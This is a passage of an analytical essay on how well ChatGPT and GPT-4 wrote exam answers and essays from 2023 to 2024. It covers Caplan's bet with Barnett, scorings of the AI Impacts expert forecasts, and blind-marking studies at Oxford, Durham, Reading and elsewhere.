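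Shapiro taught classes of about 28 and suspected a student of plagiarism only once every few semesters. Even if chatbots raised the share of cheats to 20 per cent, which he thought unrealistic, about six students would cheat, and he saw no sense in taking essays away from the other 22 to stop those six.

Shapiro had tried ChatGPT on a topic from his own course and would have given the essay an A, even though it was too short. His argument relies on few students cheating rather than on ChatGPT writing badly, and several teachers who commented on Leiter Reports disputed that so few would cheat. One had often seen figures above 60 per cent for cheating in college, but didn't say whether that meant on one paper or at any time in a degree. If 60 per cent of Shapiro's 28 students cheated, only 11 would be writing their own essays. The same commenter objected that a passing grade is testimony that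 the student has done the work, so a teacher who ignores cheating gives false testimony. Daniel Kaufman, a retired philosophy professor, had found copied work in nearly half of the take-home assignments in some introductory courses, although never in advanced ones like Shapiro's.

The commenters were also puzzled by the A. One had got C-level work at best from ChatGPT, and another had got mostly Cs, with Bs at best. They complained that it wouldn't take a position and that it made up citations. All these marks, including Lele's and Shapiro's, came from teachers who knew a machine had written the work and who had set different questions, so the range from C to A reflects differences between the teachers as much as ChatGPT's ability.

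Several of them found the faults reassuring. A community college teacher recommended asking about a specific passage and requiring quotations, and thought it might be time to worry if the technology got better. A second commenter expected well-written questions to keep defeating ChatGPT for the "medium term future." OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023, about a month after this discussion.

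### Caplan's bet with Barnett

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, bet money on his prediction. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that existing AI could beat most of their economics students. Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm exam from his autumn 2022 labour economics course and expected it to get a C-, the grade he normally gives to students who repeat some relevant slogans but show little understanding.

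The exam had six statements to judge true or false and explain in two or three sentences, worth 10 points each, and two questions to answer in four to six sentences, worth 20 points each. Caplan marks severely, so he sets an A at 60 out of 100, a B at 45, a C at 35 and a D at 25. ChatGPT got 31, as Caplan reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, posted in January 2023. It got no points on a question about what happens to mechanics' wages if the government starts to license mechanics but their work doesn't improve. Licensing reduces the number of mechanics, so wages rise, but ChatGPT answered that they might not. Caplan concluded that the program imitated a very weak student well, and suspected that its admirers were sharing only its best work.

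Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, thought Caplan had missed the point. He argues in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that a D was amazing progress, because ten years earlier a program could seldom produce a coherent answer to an economics question. He offered Caplan a bet, and Caplan accepted. By Barnett's count, Caplan had won his previous 24 bets.

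Caplan sets out the terms in *AI Bet!* By January 30, 2029, he is to give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, which may take each exam only once. Caplan marks the answers on the scale he uses for students. If the AI gets an A or A- on at least five of the six, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise, Caplan keeps the $500 that Barnett paid in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam is flawed or the marking is unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist they both accept, who can replace that exam with an earlier one. If the referee rejects more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

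Caplan justified his bet with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases. He estimated that at least 95 per cent of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and he saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception. A reader commented on the post that anyone following this rule will be right about most technologies but miss every one that changes the world.

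GPT-4 came out within two months of the bet. Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's blog, gave it the same labour economics exam, and Caplan marked the answers. It scored 73, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admits that base rates have "clearly failed" him. He writes that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029.

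If the AI had an even chance of an A on each exam, and the exams were independent, its chance of at least five As in six would be 7/64, or 11 per cent, so the path Caplan expected made him about an 8-to-1 favourite. After seeing GPT-4's answers he refused to concede, but gave himself only a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning, by luck, which implies that the AI had roughly a 90 per cent chance of an A on each exam. His estimate had almost reversed in about two months, with nearly six years of the bet left.

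Caplan says AI was the exception to a sound rule. That may be true, but the rule was a poor guide to this bet. It concerns whether technologies live up to their promises, and a technology could pass an exam and still fall short of them. The bet depended on how quickly language models would improve at answering questions. The previous ten years of language models, which Barnett looked at, were better evidence about that than the history of inventions in general.

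### Had the exam leaked?

Caplan first thought GPT-4 might have earned the A because its training data included his January post, which contained all the questions and his model answers. Friends who knew the field assured him that there was no new training data.

GPT-4 made mistakes that it would have been unlikely to make if it had memorised the post. According to the model answers, mechanics' wages will rise, and a selfish person who learns that credit markets work badly will be keener to stay in education. GPT-4 got both wrong. The A also did not depend on the two questions about what a named author had written, where GPT-4 scored full marks. If it had done only as well on those as on the other four true-or-false questions, its total would have been 63.5, still an A.

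Barnett had also given GPT-4 the exam, once and without hints, and had marked its answers strictly, for a total of 66. This time GPT-4 was right about the credit markets and wrong again about the mechanics, so the same model could give opposite answers to the same question on different runs. Caplan gave 17 points out of 20 for an answer about inflation and the minimum wage, while Barnett, who is not an economist, gave 8 for a broadly similar one. Both totals were As, but Barnett was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win him the bet.

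The best test of the leak was a new exam. On April 3, 2023, in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reported GPT-4's answers to the midterm for a course he was teaching for the first time, so there were no old exams to learn from. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Some questions concerned Caplan's published essays, which may have been in GPT-4's training data, but his students could read those too. Caplan knew he was marking a machine, which makes the result more convincing here, because a high mark for GPT-4 counted against his own $500 bet and public prediction.

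### From economics to philosophy

GPT-4 earned an A at the top of one economics class but would have failed another. *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, a post by a teacher at the University of Rochester, reports that ChatGPT scored 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 scored 4 on an exam made up of questions from recent finals in a second-year course. The Rochester questions were presumably harder to answer with familiar material.

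Caplan's exam and a philosophy essay both require stating someone else's view correctly. ChatGPT wrongly attributed to the economist Paul Krugman the claim that job losses from rising productivity justify regulation, while GPT-4 stated his view correctly. Philosophy teachers warn about this sort of misattribution, and a model that makes it less often should write better exposition.

The exam gives little evidence about the rest of the essay. Caplan awarded points for items on an answer key, and a few sentences could earn all of them. GPT-4 did not have to choose the strongest objection to a position or keep an argument going for several pages. Caplan also took off points where a philosophy marker should not, since a philosophy student may reject the teacher's conclusion and still get an A. On the new midterm, GPT-4 lost five of 15 points on a question about a universal basic income, partly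 because it did not say that the real purpose of testing one would be to convince supporters that they are wrong.

The pace of improvement is more relevant to philosophy than the grade. Caplan's verdict on ChatGPT was out of date in about two months, so philosophers who had judged AI essays by what ChatGPT wrote that winter also had reason to reconsider. Lele did so in the summer of 2023, alarmed by Slow Boring's *ChatGPT goes to Harvard*, in which the undergraduate Maya Bodnick describes the good grades that Harvard instructors gave to essays by GPT-4. Lele, who had been a teaching assistant at Harvard, thought its generous grading only partly explained the results. He could now imagine a model, a few upgrades later, writing an essay in the style of Martha Nussbaum that he could not tell from her own work. But he also remembered the excitement over free online university courses ten years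 before, and expected the next couple of years to reveal limits in language models that no further engineering would remove.

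## A second survey predicts a later date, and analysts score the first, 2022 to 2023

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, and respondents gave a later date for the school history essay than those in 2016 had. According to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August 2022. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 per cent, compared with 21 per cent in 2016. Almost all the questions were the same, but only about 6 per cent of the respondents had taken part in 2016.

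The median date for an even chance of a machine writing the essay was 2023 in the 2016 survey, seven years away, and 2025 in the 2022 survey, three years away. The blogger Scott Alexander compares the two dates in *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2023. Both appear to be medians from people who had the fixed-probabilities framing. The abstract of the 2017 paper gives 2026, which combines the two framings, so comparing it with 2025 would wrongly suggest that the forecast had moved a year earlier.

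The 2022 respondents thought the essay was fewer years away than the 2016 respondents had. But six years had passed, so they would have had to answer "one year" to keep the predicted date at 2023.

Forecasts for most of the other narrow tasks also moved later. In Alexander's table, 27 of the 32 median dates did. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and find that 15 moved later and three earlier. The tasks that moved against the trend were mostly those that had looked hardest, and their dates moved much earlier. By Alexander's figures, publishable mathematical theorems moved from 2066 to 2037, the Putnam competition from 2051 to 2027, and a bestselling book from 2046 to 2032.

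The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved, although the announcement made the change sound substantial. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the timeline had become about eight years shorter, from 45 years to 37, but six of those years had passed since the first survey. The forecast date moved only from 2061 to 2059, and the team later revised it to 2060 after small corrections to the code and data.

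### Milestones that machines had already reached

Grace and her colleagues wanted the two surveys to match, so they kept every task from 2016, including some that machines could already do. For example, the 2016 respondents gave an even chance that by 2019 a machine could play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat players who included a World Series champion, but the 2022 respondents put the even chance at 2027. Alexander lists two more such tasks, grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects and writing simple Python code. He says machines first did both in 2021, but the 2022 respondents expected both in 2025.

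The questions may be partly to blame. The Python task assumes the program receives only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, had seen many sorting programs in its training data, and two analysts who later judged the milestones disagreed at first about whether that broke the rule. A respondent who read the task strictly could reasonably have thought that no machine had done it. The AI Impacts questionnaire also kept background notes from 2016. Respondents in 2022 saw a note, citing a 2015 paper, that deep networks "currently" often need hundreds of examples to learn a category, and another describing the state of Lego-building robots as of 2016. Such notes could have made the field seem less advanced than it was, but the essay question had none.

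Another excuse Alexander considers is that researchers asked about something already done might have assumed they had misunderstood the question, and so answered with a few years. To test this, he looks at five tasks that he and the other graders judged nobody had managed before ChatGPT, which came out nearly four months after the survey closed. The respondents had put these tasks four, five, five, nine and ten years away, much the same as the other tasks. Since "feasible" meant that a leading lab could do the task in less than a year, the right answer for all five was zero.

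The test depends on the judgement that ChatGPT did all five tasks, which is doubtful for two of them. Those two required a program to answer any easily googled question better than an expert, "having found the answers on the internet", but ChatGPT couldn't search the web when it came out. The ten-year forecast, for giving good answers to questions that have no definite answer, is harder to excuse.

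### The 2016 forecasts get a Brier score

By early 2023 enough time had passed to check some of the 2016 forecasts. Patrick Levermore, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gave them a Brier score in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). He warned that he had written the post quickly and had not checked it to the organisation's usual standard.

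Levermore used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing and judged what machines had publicly done by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. A task that a lab completes today was feasible up to a year ago, so he compared these outcomes with the forecasts for five and a half years. Few of the median answers were exactly five and a half years, so he rounded down to the last probability that a forecast had reached, with a minimum of 10 per cent. For example, if the respondents gave a task a 10 per cent chance within five years and 50 per cent within ten, he scored it as 10 per cent.

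Levermore judged that machines had reached 10 of the 32 milestones. The penalties follow from the medians and verdicts that he lists:

| Forecast after rounding | Reached | Not reached | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 6, at 0.81 each | 18, at 0.01 each | 5.04 |
| 50 per cent | 3, at 0.25 each | 4, at 0.25 each | 1.75 |
| 90 per cent | 1, at 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| All | 10 | 22 | 6.80 |

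The average penalty was 0.21 (6.80 divided by 32), a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. Six milestones, including transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions, account for more than two thirds of the total penalty. Respondents had expected each to take longer. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

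Levermore then asked whether the respondents had been too optimistic or too pessimistic. Multiplying every wait by 1.5 would have given a score of 0.26, and dividing by 1.5 would have given 0.29. With a factor of 1.2, the scores were 0.25 and 0.24 respectively. He took this as a modest reason to trust the experts' dates over much earlier or later ones. The gaps may be smaller than he thought. Applying his rounding rule to the medians in his table gives about 0.24 for waits multiplied by 1.5 and 0.25 for waits divided by 1.5, though the original dates still score best.

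The respondents were good at predicting how many milestones machines would reach. Levermore estimated that their forecasts implied about nine, and he counted ten. They were much less good at predicting which ones. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 would be reached, and gave every task a 31 per cent chance, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that total in 2016, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows how little telling the tasks apart contributed to the respondents' score.

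Levermore saw more skill in the forecasts than that. He shuffled them at random among the milestones, got a score of 0.31, and inferred that the experts had some idea which areas would move fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and that shuffle scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. Roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts, which is some evidence of skill but not strong evidence.

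He also worried that rounding down was unfair to the experts, but it makes very little difference. Interpolating linearly between the stated probabilities to five and a half years gives a score of about 0.22. The forecasts for tasks like Python code improve, but the one for Angry Birds gets worse, because the stated chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent and no machine had beaten the best players.

Who decides whether a milestone counts as reached matters far more. Levermore's first version of the post gave a score of 0.19. Readers argued with him, and two days later he changed two verdicts. He decided that machines had not beaten the very best Starcraft players, but this did not affect the score because the penalty for a 50 per cent forecast is 0.25 either way. He also decided that machines could now explain their moves in computer games. The forecast for that was 10 per cent, so its penalty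 went from 0.01 to 0.81, which accounted for the whole rise to 0.21.

The evidence for it was thin. Levermore had played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its own moves well, and had asked it to imagine watching another program play a video game and say what that program was doing. An explanation of an imagined game is no evidence that ChatGPT could explain a real program's choices. Levermore acknowledged that the scoring was subjective, and gave a 90 per cent range of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones reached. If the experts had given every doubtful milestone a 10 per cent chance, their score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34.

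### Had a machine written the essay?

Levermore put the essay among the 22 milestones that machines had not reached. He had looked for a school essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had received high marks but couldn't find one, and he thought somebody would have publicised it by then. He did find that a history teacher had given two essays by ChatGPT 9 out of 20 or lower, and that a university essay on social policy had received 53, a lower second, after someone picked out the better paragraphs. He had also seen a newspaper report that academics thought some of ChatGPT's exam answers deserved full marks, but the report gave no source.

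Readers gave Levermore more evidence. One pointed to Antony Aumann, a philosophy professor at Northern Michigan University, who had read an essay on the morality of burqa bans and thought it easily the best in his world religions class. The student admitted to using ChatGPT. Levermore didn't count the essay because the student had probably done an unknown share of the work.

Another reader gave ChatGPT the survey's sample question, about whaling and the industrial revolution, told it that it was the highest-scoring student in the class, and asked for 1,200 words. ChatGPT produced fewer than 500. A friend of hers who taught history gave the essay 5 out of 9 on the British scale for pupils aged 14 to 16, and said it might get a 6. The teacher praised the grammar and structure, but wanted deeper analysis and more specifics, such as the names of people or companies. A 5 is a strong pass but not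 a high grade. This was one essay with one marker, who may well have known that ChatGPT wrote it, but it is the only trial here that used the survey's question.

In the Asterisk article, Alexander says the same milestone was reached in 2023, the year the 2016 respondents had forecast. He doesn't cite a graded essay. His opening paragraphs say that AI had started writing high-school essays the year before, which would make the forecast a year late. He acknowledges that deciding when AI first achieved something is "hard and subjective".

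The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Levermore considered only what AI could do by February 2023, while Alexander published in June. GPT-4 came out in between, and its exams and essays soon got good marks. When a reader showed Levermore essays from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model newer than ChatGPT's, he agreed that they met the standard. He later thought that GPT-4 did too, though he hadn't looked closely. He left his published verdict unchanged because the new models came after his cut-off.

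He could have changed it under the survey's definition. OpenAI must have been close to finishing these models in February, so the essay was "feasible" then even if the public couldn't see it. The same reasoning suggests that Alexander's date is too late. If GPT-4 could write a highly graded essay in March 2023, a leading lab was less than a year away from one sometime in 2022, so the task became feasible before the forecast year. It was probably already feasible when the 2022 respondents predicted it was three years away.

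The verdict on the essay changes the 2016 respondents' score by a small amount, and the size depends on the rounding. Their median answers were a 10 per cent chance within 2 years, 50 per cent within 7 and 90 per cent within 15. At five and a half years, Levermore's rule rounds the forecast down to 10 per cent:

- If machines had not managed the essay, the penalty is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.
- If they had, it is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

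The difference of 0.80, spread over 32 milestones, moves the average by 0.025, from 0.21 to about 0.24. A smooth curve through the same three answers gives about 38 per cent at five and a half years, which better reflects what the respondents thought. The penalty is then 0.14 for a miss and 0.38 for a success, so the essay verdict moves the average by less than 0.01. Much of the verdict's apparent importance comes from assigning a forecast of 10 per cent at five and a half years to people who said "50 per cent in seven years".

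Even if AI succeeded in 2023, the forecast is less impressive than "exactly on time" suggests. The respondents' forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of success by 2018 and a 90 per cent chance by 2031, and the same smooth curve gives the seventh year itself only about an 8 per cent chance. The respondents saw 2023 as a sensible middle date, and 2020 or 2027 would not have surprised them. The forecast's accuracy also depends on which version one checks. If the essay arrived in 2023, the combined forecast of 9.6 years reported by Grace and colleagues was about three years too late, roughly the same size of error as in the 2022 forecast, and the forecast from respondents given the fixed-years framing was 13 years too late.

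### Alexander's case for luck

Alexander counted six milestones that the 2016 respondents had expected too early and six too late, and concluded that they had no consistent bias. (The dates in his table suggest that eight came later than expected or were overdue.) Only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside their 90 per cent limit. He wrote that he would have been in awe of the respondents if he hadn't seen the second survey.

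He counted nine milestones that had been reached before the median date in the 2022 forecasts, and none that had been reached on time or late. Eight of the nine were reached even before the date by which respondents had given them a 10 per cent chance. A similar group of experts had answered the same questions and done much worse, so he suspected that the first group had been lucky.

The count of nine early milestones and none late is weaker evidence than it looks, because no milestone could yet have been late. Alexander was writing in the middle of 2023, and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds. Even a perfectly calibrated panel would have had some early milestones and no late ones by then, though fewer than nine early. Machines had also reached three of the nine before the survey began. However, the count omits two milestones that would also have been early,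 transcribing speech and building a video from a new angle. Both are among the eleven that Alexander's earlier table, for the 2016 forecasts, marks as reached, but his table for the 2022 forecasts leaves them out.

The better evidence is that so many tasks were achieved before their 10 per cent dates. A panel that gives 32 tasks at most a 10 per cent chance in the coming year should expect about three of them to happen. Excluding the three that had already been achieved leaves at least five, and also excluding the two that required a web search leaves at least three, about as many as the panel should have expected. So the new achievements alone don't show that the 2022 respondents forecast badly. Their mistakes about tasks already done look worst, but are also the easiest to excuse, because the respondents may have read the task descriptions strictly.

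In his other argument, Alexander compares the order in which the 2022 respondents expected machines to do the tasks with the order in which machines did them. He found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The 2022 respondents expected machines to master Angry Birds first, and the 2016 respondents had expected it almost first, but machines had still not mastered it.

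With 32 tasks, a correlation this small could easily come from chance. The true correlation could also be moderate, since most of the milestones had not yet been reached and nobody knew in what order they would be. Alexander later uses the same figure to argue that the forecasts contain "more than zero information", but it can't really support that claim either.

Angry Birds is also weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts were. The survey asked what a leading lab could do if it chose to, not what labs would find worth doing, and no leading lab seems to have cared about the game. Levermore guessed that if the top labs had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40 to 50 per cent chance of managing two of four neglected tasks: Angry Birds, folding laundry, learning Atari games quickly, and beating the best Go players with only as much practice as a human gets.

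Still, Alexander's suspicion has some support. Most respondents hadn't studied how their own field progresses, and Grace and colleagues concede that the respondents weren't known to have any unusual skill at forecasting. Their answers also differed depending on how the question was framed, which suggests that many of them made up an answer on the spot. Alexander proposes a way they might have done it.

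### Platt's law

Platt's law is named after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of AI able to do everything people can do tend to put it about 30 years after the date of the forecast. Alexander thinks the number appeals to forecasters for social reasons. Thirty years is too far off for anyone to ask which research will get there, but soon enough to be interesting, and the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check.

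He extends the idea to nearer tasks. Suppose researchers say "six years" when they mean that a problem is hard but not impossible and that colleagues are doing good work on it. Researchers asked in 2016 will say 2022, and researchers asked in 2022 will say 2028. If a machine does the task in 2023, the first group will look like much better forecasters than the second, although both gave the same answer for the same reason.

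Comparing the two surveys can test this. If people always predict that AI is the same number of years away, the predicted date should slip by six years between 2016 and 2022, and if they have a stable belief about the date, it shouldn't slip at all. Alexander found a median slip of three years over the 32 tasks, halfway between the two. The mean was only about one year because the three big moves, in mathematics and fiction, were toward earlier dates. The table's figures for advanced AI are the combined forecasts from Grace and colleagues.

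| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Slip in six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| School history essay, 50 per cent | 2023 (7 years away) | 2025 (3 years) | 2 years |
| Median of the 32 tasks, 50 per cent | | | 3 years |
| Machines better at every task, 10 per cent | 2025 (9 years) | 2029 (7 years) | 4 years |
| Machines better at every task, 50 per cent | 2061 (45 years) | 2060 (38 years) | −1 year |
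| All occupations automatable, 10 per cent | 2036 (20 years) | 2050 (28 years) | 14 years |
| All occupations automatable, 50 per cent | 2138 (122 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 26 years |

Platt's law in its original form fails. It says that forecasts always put AI that can do everything 30 years away, but neither of these two surveys did, and the date they gave stayed almost the same. The date for automating all occupations slipped by much more than the six years between the surveys, which is also more than the law predicts. In the October 2023 survey, the date for a 50% chance of machines being better at every task moved much earlier, to 2047, only 24 years away. That wouldn't have happened if forecasts always named the same distance.

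The halfway figure is misleading for the narrow tasks, because few of them slipped by about three years. Twelve slipped by five years or more, roughly what we would expect if the predicted wait had stayed the same, and nine moved by a year or less in either direction. The reason seems to be that respondents favored round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median answers were exactly ten years, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five. A task that went from "ten years" to "five years" moved only from 2026 to 2027, while one that stayed at "ten years" slipped six years, to 2032.

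That fits Alexander's picture of people choosing a number that sounds reasonable. But on many tasks the respondents also chose fewer years than before, as people would if they had noticed some of the progress and underestimated the rest. The essay is one of these tasks. If respondents had still placed it seven years away, they would have said 2029, but they said 2025.

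## ChatGPT and GPT-4 are marked against students, 2023 to 2024

When Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, he could not find a highly graded essay that a machine had written alone. That summer Maya Bodnick, the Harvard undergraduate whose results alarmed Lele, collected several. She gave GPT-4 the essay questions from seven first-year courses and asked the professors and teaching assistants to mark its essays. Her test did not have the same people mark AI work and students' work on the same assignment, but researchers elsewhere were starting to run that comparison.

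### GPT-4's grades at Harvard

GPT-4 got three As, an A-, a B, a B- and a Pass. Slow Boring gives the average as 3.57 on the American four-point scale, between a B+ and an A-. The article first listed an eighth mark, a C for first-year writing, but the site withdrew it because the graduate student who gave it didn't teach that course. GBH's radio interview *Maya Bodnick passed her freshman year at Harvard. So did ChatGPT* (2023) still has the older average of 3.3, which includes the C.

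According to the article, Bodnick told the markers that each essay "might have been written by me or the AI", but in the interview she says she told them that half were hers. GPT-4 had written all of them. Markers may have been harsh if they suspected a machine, or kind if they thought a recent student had written the essay. Bodnick doesn't report asking them to guess the author, so it's unclear which happened. They also didn't mark any other students' essays alongside GPT-4's.

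Bodnick's only change to the text was to join several responses to reach the required length, because GPT-4 wrote only about 750 words at a time. The essays had no citations, and she asked the markers to overlook this, so the test could not expose the invented sources that teachers were complaining about.

GPT-4 did best when an assignment spelled out its parts. One course asked for a president's three greatest successes and three greatest failures. GPT-4 chose Harry Truman, and the teaching assistant gave the paper an A for meeting each requirement. Steven Levitsky gave the B- to a paper on why Latin America has had so many presidential crises. He complained that it ignored the arguments for presidential systems and left out economics, and that Venezuela was a poor example. A philosophy marker would make much the same complaint about a paper that skipped the best objection to its thesis,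 so the B- is probably a better guide than the As to how GPT-4 would have done in philosophy.

### Old English poetry at Oxford

First-year English students at Oxford write commentaries on short passages of medieval poetry, often in Old English, which modern readers can't follow without training. Revell, Yeadon and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT versus human essayists*, chose this task partly because a model's training data probably contains little about it. They took 28 commentaries that students had written before ChatGPT came out, on seven passages from *Beowulf* and two other poems, and had GPT-4 write commentaries on the same passages. They prompted it with the students' instruction to put the passage in context and analyse its content and style, slightly reworded and sometimes with a word count added.

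GPT-4 produced 48 commentaries. The researchers threw out eight that were bulleted lists, ignored the passage or closely resembled other outputs, and changed American spellings to British ones in the remaining 40. Experienced Oxford markers graded these alongside the students' work without knowing which was which, although they knew that the study was about AI. The students averaged 63.57 and GPT-4 averaged 60.46. Both averages were upper seconds, though GPT-4's was only just above the boundary.

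The p-value for this gap was 0.10, meaning that if GPT-4 and the students were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. That is too often to rule out chance, so the paper reports no statistically significant difference. This does not show that the two were equal. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true gaps that fit the data) from GPT-4 being half a mark ahead to the students being almost seven marks ahead, and seven marks is most of a degree class.

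The study was also unlikely to find a difference of moderate size. Revell and colleagues counted a gap as significant only if the p-value was below 0.01, stricter than the usual 0.05. If the students had been five marks better, a study of this size would have found a significant gap only about half the time. To show that two groups are equal, researchers have to choose in advance a gap they consider negligible, perhaps two marks, and collect enough essays to rule out a larger one.

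The best single estimate from Oxford is that the students scored three marks higher, but more than half of that gap comes from two GPT-4 essays, which one marker gave 25 and 30. Without those two marks, GPT-4's average would have been 62.2. Each essay had only one marker, so a weak essay is hard to distinguish from a harsh marker, and Revell and colleagues report that the marking was inconsistent. Suspicion that an essay was machine-written may also have affected the marks. One AI essay mistook Beowulf's fight with Grendel for his fight with Grendel's mother, which couldn't have come up in that exam. The marker realised that a machine had written the essay and failed it, though it met some of the criteria reasonably well.

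### Short essays at Durham

Durham University's physics department teaches a module on the history and philosophy of physics, with questions such as "Is there a satisfactory interpretation of quantum mechanics?" Students have 48 hours to answer five of them in up to 300 words each. For *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays*, Yeadon, Agra and colleagues (2024) collected 60 submissions of five essays each, half written by students before ChatGPT's release and half by GPT-4. Five people who had worked on the module marked all 60 without knowing who had written them.

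The students averaged 66.9 and GPT-4 averaged 65.7. The p-value, 0.107, was almost the same as at Oxford, but this result is much better evidence that the two were close, because with 300 marks the confidence interval runs only from GPT-4 being a fraction of a mark ahead to the students being about two and a half marks ahead. The interval should be somewhat wider, since the 300 marks belong to only 60 submissions. Yeadon and colleagues estimate from the spread of marks that 81 per cent of GPT-4's submissions would get at least an upper second. The same calculation gives 89 per cent for the students. For firsts, it gives about 25 per cent for GPT-4 and 29 per cent for the students.

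GPT-4 had more help here than at Oxford. The researchers rewrote each question ten times and added suggestions from the syllabus. One version of the question about quantum mechanics told the model to examine de Broglie and Bohm's theory as an alternative to the mainstream view. The students had to decide for themselves which interpretation was worth discussing, and that choice is a large part of writing a philosophy essay. An essay of 300 words also leaves little room for an objection and a reply.

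### Fake students at Reading

In the summer of 2023, the psychology department at the University of Reading tested GPT-4 in real exams. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 scripts to five online exams that students took at home. Unlike Caplan, who knew he was marking GPT-4, the Reading markers did not know about the test.

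Some exams asked for four answers of up to 200 words each, and others for a single essay of 1,500 words. The prompt contained the question, a word count and a request to refer to academic literature without a separate list of references. GPT-4 tended to stop early on the essays, so the researchers told it to continue and joined the pieces without adding transitions. They discarded no answers and made almost no edits beyond formatting the essays and removing any reference lists.

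| Exam | Format | Student scripts | AI scripts | AI scripts flagged | Chance that AI scripts beat as many random student scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, module 1 | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 | Nearly 100 per cent |
| First year, module 2 | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 | Nearly 100 per cent |
| Second year, module 1 | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 | Nearly 100 per cent |
| Second year, module 2 | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 | Nearly 100 per cent |
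| Final year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 | 19 per cent |

The last column shows how often the AI scripts had a higher median mark than a random group of student scripts of the same size, over repeated draws. With 14 or 16 scripts in a group, a fairly modest advantage is enough to produce a figure near 100 per cent, so such a figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 outscored nearly every student. Across all five exams, 16 per cent of student scripts scored above the AI median for their module, and GPT-4's marks were on average about half a degree class higher than the students'.

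Scarfe and colleagues' abstract gives an overall chance of 83.4 per cent that the AI scripts would do better. That looks like a plain average of the five exams, four near 100 per cent and one at 19. It describes none of them well, and it obscures the 19 per cent result, which matters most here.

The students in this comparison may have used AI too, since they took the exams at home seven months after ChatGPT's release. Scarfe and colleagues think some probably did. The Oxford and Durham trials avoided the problem by using older essays.

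### Does AI do worse on final-year work?

First-year exams mostly test whether students understand the material. By the final year, markers expect students to know the literature and argue for their own views, so an upper second is harder to earn. If GPT-4 did well only in the early years of a degree, it could have looked like a good student without being able to do good final-year work.

The Reading result suggests this but can't establish it. A 19 per cent chance of winning implies that the middle-ranked of the three AI essays beat only about 28 per cent of the students' essays. But if GPT-4 had been as good as the students, three essays would still do this badly or worse about one time in five. One question also required a picture of a well-designed object, so the researchers chose a revolving door and wrote it into the prompt.

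The Open University ran a much larger test between March and July 2024. NCFE, the education charity that funded the study, reports in *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University* that 43 markers graded 944 scripts on 59 questions. AI answers passed on 58 of the questions. Their marks were highest at the level just below a degree and fell at each of the three undergraduate levels. The pattern was similar in another Open University trial, which used computing exams. Advance HE's *Assessment practices and student behaviours surrounding Generative AI* reports that all of ChatGPT's undergraduate scripts passed and that those for the introductory module did especially well.

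The decline with level therefore seems real, but the reason is less clear. Scarfe and colleagues suggest that AI struggles with more abstract reasoning, and cite *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2023). In that study, at New York University Abu Dhabi, three graders per course marked students' and ChatGPT's answers in random order. ChatGPT equalled or beat the students on nine of the 32 courses. But the gap between them was smaller on the questions that demanded the most knowledge and thought than on those that demanded a moderate amount, which is not what we would expect if AI struggled with abstract reasoning. On questions that called for creativity, ChatGPT averaged 7.5 and the students 7.9.

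Missing course material may be a better explanation. Final-year questions often depend on particular texts, and the prompts in the Reading study included none of them, while the students had their course materials open. A student who pasted in the lecture notes might have got a better essay from the same model.

Longer assignments don't seem to have lowered GPT-4's marks. It did as well on Reading's second-year essays as on the short answers, even though it wrote the essays in pieces. At Harvard, papers of six to nine pages got As, and a paper of five to seven pages got the B-. No exam set both formats to the same students, however, so these tests don't cleanly separate the effect of length from that of level.

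### In philosophy departments

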